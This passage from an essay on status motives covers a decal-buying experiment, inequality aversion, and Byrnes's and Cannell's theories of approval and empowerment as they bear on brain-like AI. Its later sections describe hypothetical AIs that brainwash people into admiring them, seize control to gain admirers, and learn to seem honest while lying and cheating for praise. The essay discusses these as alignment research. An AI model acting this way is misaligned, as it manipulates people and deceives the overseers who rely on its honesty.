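where b is larger than a, so a small shortfall hurts more than a small lead pleases. The person's status is the average of these values over all peers. Pride rises toward 1 but never gets there, which makes it bounded but not satiable.

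In the running example, A has 50 units, B has 30 and C has 20. With a at 0.05, A's pride is as follows.

| Event | A's leads over B and C | A's pride | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 20 and 30 | 0.704 | |
| A makes 10 | 30 and 40 | 0.821 | 0.116 |
| A takes 10 from B | 40 and 40 | 0.865 | 0.160 |
| A destroys 10 of B's | 30 and 30 | 0.777 | 0.072 |
| Everyone's holdings double | 40 and 60 | 0.907 | 0.203 |
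| Everyone gains 10 | 20 and 30 | 0.704 | 0 |

A gains more from making 10 units than from destroying 10 of B's, because making them extends both of its leads. Owning all 100 units would raise its pride to 0.993. More than half of that gain comes from the first 10 units it takes from B, so even a small disadvantage to taking more would stop A well before it owned all 100.

The formula makes the leader cautious but the agent in last place reckless. Suppose that b is 0.15, and that the three agents face the same takeover fight as before, which leaves the winner with 50 units. This applies the formula to gambles, which the experiment didn't include. A attacks only if its chance of winning is above 85%, compared with 70% for an agent that wants the largest margin over its best rival. B attacks if its chance is above 16%. C prefers a fight even if it is certain to lose, because the fight will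 ruin one of the two agents it envies as well, and being 50 units behind the other is hardly worse than being 30 behind.

Taken literally, the formula can't explain what people did in Essex. The difference between the deepest envy and the fullest pride is worth less than two tokens, but people who bought decals spent about eight or more on average, so the formula needs a multiplier. If we multiply both values by 20 and set a at 0.2, a person whose only peer has bought 10 decals buys about 17, because beyond a lead of 7 another decal adds less value than the token it costs. Doubling the multiplier adds only 3.5 decals to the lead. If decals were free, this person would keep buying them indefinitely.

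The ceiling is an assumption. The predictions the researchers tested require each further unit of lead to matter less, but a logarithm of the lead has that property too, and it has no upper limit. People in the experiment also couldn't get very far ahead, since most earned between 20 and 30 tokens in an early round.

The stakes were also low, so participants may have bought decals for reasons other than status. The share who bought none fell from 73% in round 10 to 27% in round 11, before anyone had revised a purchase. The new instructions seem to have prompted more people to buy, which suggests that some were trying to make a dull task more interesting or doing what they thought the researchers wanted. Freer and colleagues were surprised by the jump in buying and call for replications with different tasks and wording.

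### People who dislike being ahead

A different kind of study asks people how satisfied they would be with various outcomes for themselves and others. In *Social Utility, Inequality Aversion, and Rank-Status*, Cavve, Hurlstone and Farrell asked about attributes that included income, attractiveness and vacation time. Their first study involved one peer and their second involved two. They then identified the model that best fitted each person's ratings.

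More people fitted Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt's 1999 model of inequality aversion than any other, including rank. In that model, a person's utility is

x − α × (average shortfall) − β × (average lead),

where x is what they have and α is at least as large as β. Neither weight is negative, so a lead is never welcome in itself. In the running example, if A gives one unit to B or C, it loses that unit but its average lead shrinks by 1.5. It therefore gives units away if β is above two-thirds. If β is lower it keeps them, but only because it wants the units.

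This seems to contradict the Essex model, in which people take pride in a lead. The two studies may have asked about different things. A person may prefer equal shares when someone else hands out the money, and still enjoy outdoing others with what they have earned.

People's status motives also differ. Cavve and colleagues found that inequality aversion fitted only a plurality of their participants, a smaller proportion than in studies that hadn't tested it against competing models. They also cite a 2015 study by Beranek and colleagues in which people on average disliked being ahead, but about a third preferred it. If people who enjoy being ahead try harder to get there, they will be overrepresented at the top, and the average person will be a poor guide to how leaders behave.

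Rank does better in research on wages. According to Cavve and colleagues, a 2008 study by Brown and colleagues found that British employees' rank in a comparison group predicted their satisfaction with pay. When the same researchers used hypothetical wages, a model that includes rank fitted slightly better than inequality aversion, but the design made the two hard to tell apart. They differ clearly when there is only one peer, because rank predicts a single jump in satisfaction when a person overtakes the peer, while inequality aversion predicts that satisfaction peaks at equality and declines on either side.

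### Do people with high status want more?

In *The Possession of High Status Strengthens the Status Motive*, Anderson, Hildreth and Sharps (2020) found that people with high status wanted status more than people with low status did, which suggests that reaching first place doesn't satisfy people. The difference appeared even when the researchers had assigned status at random, so it can't be due only to ambitious people rising. In *The more you have, the more you want?*, Wang, Jetten and Steffens (2020) similarly found a stronger desire for wealth and status among people of higher social class.

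These findings are hard to reconcile with a desire that fades once someone has done well, but they don't show that each further step up is worth more than the last. Anderson and colleagues found that people with high status were more confident of getting or keeping it, which partly explained why they wanted it more. People can want something more because it seems attainable. A strong desire for high status may also be a desire not to lose it, and an agent that cares only about first place would have that desire too.

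### Could a brain contain such a formula?

All of these models include the comparison directly in a person's utility. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, thinks that status is too abstract for evolution to have built in as a goal. He is interested in what he calls brain-like AI, a hypothetical system that would learn the way he thinks the human brain does. Such a system has a reward function, which marks some experiences as good and others as bad. Programmers would write the AI's reward function, whereas evolution supplied the human one, which marks pain as bad and eating when hungry as good.

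Byrnes (2022), in *Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, explains the difficulty with an example. An acquaintance called Rita says something about politics that implies she thinks he is stupid, and it stings. His brain learned about Rita, politics and the meaning of her sentence during his lifetime. Genes can't contain an instruction to react to the neurons that represent Rita, because they don't determine which neurons those will be.

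His proposed solution relies on overlap between concepts. The thought "his stomach is getting punched" shares some of its activity with "my stomach is getting punched", so it triggers a faint version of the same cringe. An innate circuit could detect that faint signal, treat it as a sign of what another person is feeling, and respond with a reward or a penalty.

*Social drives 2* (Byrnes, 2025) develops this into a theory of "Approval Reward". A person gets a reward when someone else, especially a friend or an idol, feels good while thinking about or dealing with them, and a penalty when the other person feels bad. Imagining the other person's reaction produces a weaker reward. Byrnes suspects that many people imagine such reactions thousands of times a day, and he identifies the resulting reward with pride.

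The reward that leads people to seek status also leads them to seek credit, avoid blame, and follow the norms of those they admire. They copy people whose opinion matters to them, so thirteen-year-olds copy seventeen-year-olds and ignore forty-year-olds. Some writers think all of this is a pursuit of prestige, but Byrnes disagrees slightly. He thinks that if he brings Zoe good news, the reward comes from her being happy with him now, and any gain in her later opinion of him is incidental. He concedes that the two theories predict more or less the same behavior.

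A desire for approval differs from a desire for rank, share or margin because approval isn't a comparison. A and B can admire each other, but they can't both be first. If A wants admiration from B and C, destroying B's units doesn't help A unless it raises somebody's opinion of A, and killing B removes half of A's audience. Byrnes doesn't think approval covers everything people mean by status, though. *Social status part 2/2* also proposes an innate drive to feel feared, and an agent with that drive might well find destruction useful.

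In his view, envy, which is prominent in the Essex model, may not be a social instinct. If Sally has a juice box and he doesn't, seeing it makes him think of juice he can't have, and an empty shop shelf could frustrate him in much the same way. This explanation fits juice better than decals, because people have little reason to crave a picture of a logo that will disappear in a minute, except that other people have more of them.

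The theory is still speculative. Nobody has identified the groups of neurons it requires, and Byrnes has revised it repeatedly. In June 2026 he advised readers to skip *Valence & Liking / Admiring*, an earlier version of his account.

*Evolution did a surprising good job at aligning humans...to social status* challenges Byrnes's view that status can't be a built-in target. It argues that evolution somehow made human brains reliably learn what high status is, and then made many people want it. People pursue prestige on internet forums, where they never see one another's faces, so they can't be responding only to smiles and glances. Byrnes replies that the reward starts with real encounters and spreads to situations with a similar meaning. He expects the difference between wanting approval and wanting status to show if people become addicted to flattery from AI companions, which would give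 them approval without status in the usual sense.

### Manufactured admirers

In a later essay, Byrnes considers a superintelligence that wants people to admire it. It could brainwash them into adoring fans, then alter their brains so that they could feel far more adoration than any human has felt. *Some possible examples of misgeneralization of status* mentions a similar AI from Max Harms's novel *Crystal Society*, a character called Face that maximises how much people worship it.

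Such an agent would not benefit from human extinction, but it would have good reason to take control. Its desire resembles a desire for resources, with admirers as the resource. It would keep wanting more admirers and stronger admiration even after reaching first place.

Diminishing returns might not do much to limit how much an AI spends on status. In a discussion below *Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, Byrnes suggests that an AI could divide its time among several drives if its reward were something like log(eating) + log(social status). If each unit of its budget yields one unit of either, it spends half its budget on status, which is 50 units out of 100 but 500,000 out of a million. If we replace log(social status) with the Essex curve for pride, 1 − e^(−0.05s), where s is its spending on status, it spends about 26 units out of 100 and only about 216 out of a million. Both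 curves flatten, but only the Essex curve keeps spending on status small as the budget grows.

Byrnes presents the argument as a dialogue between a pessimist and an optimist. The pessimist thinks wanting approval keeps people honest because they might get caught. Byrnes admits that when he is tempted to lie, he pictures himself being found out and feels ashamed. A superintelligence could make plans in which discovery was practically impossible, so it would have nothing to fear.

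The optimist answers that approval also produces pride, which doesn't depend on results in the same way. People can care how they would look to Jesus or a cartoon character without trying to brainwash the character. Byrnes notices that he worries about being caught in a lie even when the other person wouldn't mind much, but is hardly bothered by annoying people with an opinion he is sure is right. He concludes that he cares about being honest, and that imagining being caught mostly reminds him of this.

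The pessimist objects that pride may need occasional contact with real people who can disapprove, and that people with unchecked power over others often behave very badly. The optimist points to Lee Kuan Yew, who led Singapore for decades and in Byrnes's view stayed fairly humble, and hopes that designers could adjust whatever makes the contact necessary. One politician is thin evidence, particularly as he never had absolute power. Byrnes thinks pride can survive an extreme imbalance of power, but only if the designers set it up correctly.

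Byrnes suggests starting from something the AI already likes, a plan he calls his favorite but expects to fail. An AI that learns its virtues from a person whose approval it wants will probably learn to seem honest before it learns to be honest, because seeming honest earns the approval. He expects such an AI to become an ordinary status-seeker, willing to lie and cheat for praise. An AI that hates being confused and enjoys understanding things might instead come to admire others who care about the truth, and then take pride in being like them. Byrnes thinks something similar happened to him.

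### Status as learned influence

Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and the brain, disagrees with Byrnes and argues that status needs no special reward. He thinks the brain learns mainly by seeking empowerment, which is how much its actions influence the future. Empowerment is usually measured as the mutual information between actions and later states of the world. An agent that can reliably bring about any one of eight outcomes has three bits of empowerment, and an agent whose actions make no difference has none.

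On this view, infants learn to control their limbs because this increases their influence. They then discover that much of what happens to them depends on what their parents believe and want, so they learn to influence that too. Status is a good proxy for influence over other minds, and children come to value it without working out why.

Byrnes doubts that people want status only because it is useful for almost everything. If that were the reason, he would not expect some people to want it much more than others, and this difference seems to depend partly on genes. Cannell replies that genes could set the balance between curiosity and empowerment, which would make some children more interested in the world and others more interested in people. Byrnes also doubts that a brain can tell what is empowering in general. Lock picks help in a city if you get locked out, but they are useless weight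 on a mountain and a liability if the police search you. Cannell answers that the brain only has to estimate influence from what it knows at the time.

Byrnes gives an example of admiration that serves no purpose. He would be much more pleased to learn that Tom Hanks secretly thought highly of him than that an obscure official did, even if the official could do more for him. This shows that people don't calculate what each admirer could do for them. It doesn't refute Cannell, because a learned liking for famous admirers could easily persist in cases where it isn't useful. The Essex results are also inconclusive. Decals brought no influence, and in the anonymous sessions they couldn't earn anyone approval, but people could have brought habits of seeking influence or approval with them into the laboratory.

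Byrnes says some psychopaths seem to have almost no desire to be liked or admired, which may be a better clue. If these people still want to control others, as psychopaths often do, then a desire for influence isn't enough to produce a desire for admiration.

The dispute affects how to design a brain-like AI. If Byrnes is right, programmers could leave approval out of the reward function, or include a modified form of it to encourage honesty and respect for norms. If Cannell is right, an AI that learned by seeking empowerment would pursue status among people without any such reward, for as long as people had influence worth having. It might stop once it could control events without them. Cannell is still fairly optimistic, because he expects early brain-like AIs to absorb human values from human data, and wants designers to copy human altruism as well.

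Language models already learn from human data, so they can describe envy and pride whether or not either affects what they do. A model asked Solnick and Hemenway's question about relative income may just repeat what it has read about their survey. A version of the Essex experiment would be a better test. Researchers could give several models a budget they need for their work and let them spend part of it on a worthless score that the others can see. A model that wanted only first place would buy just enough to lead, while one that wanted a wide margin would keep buying.
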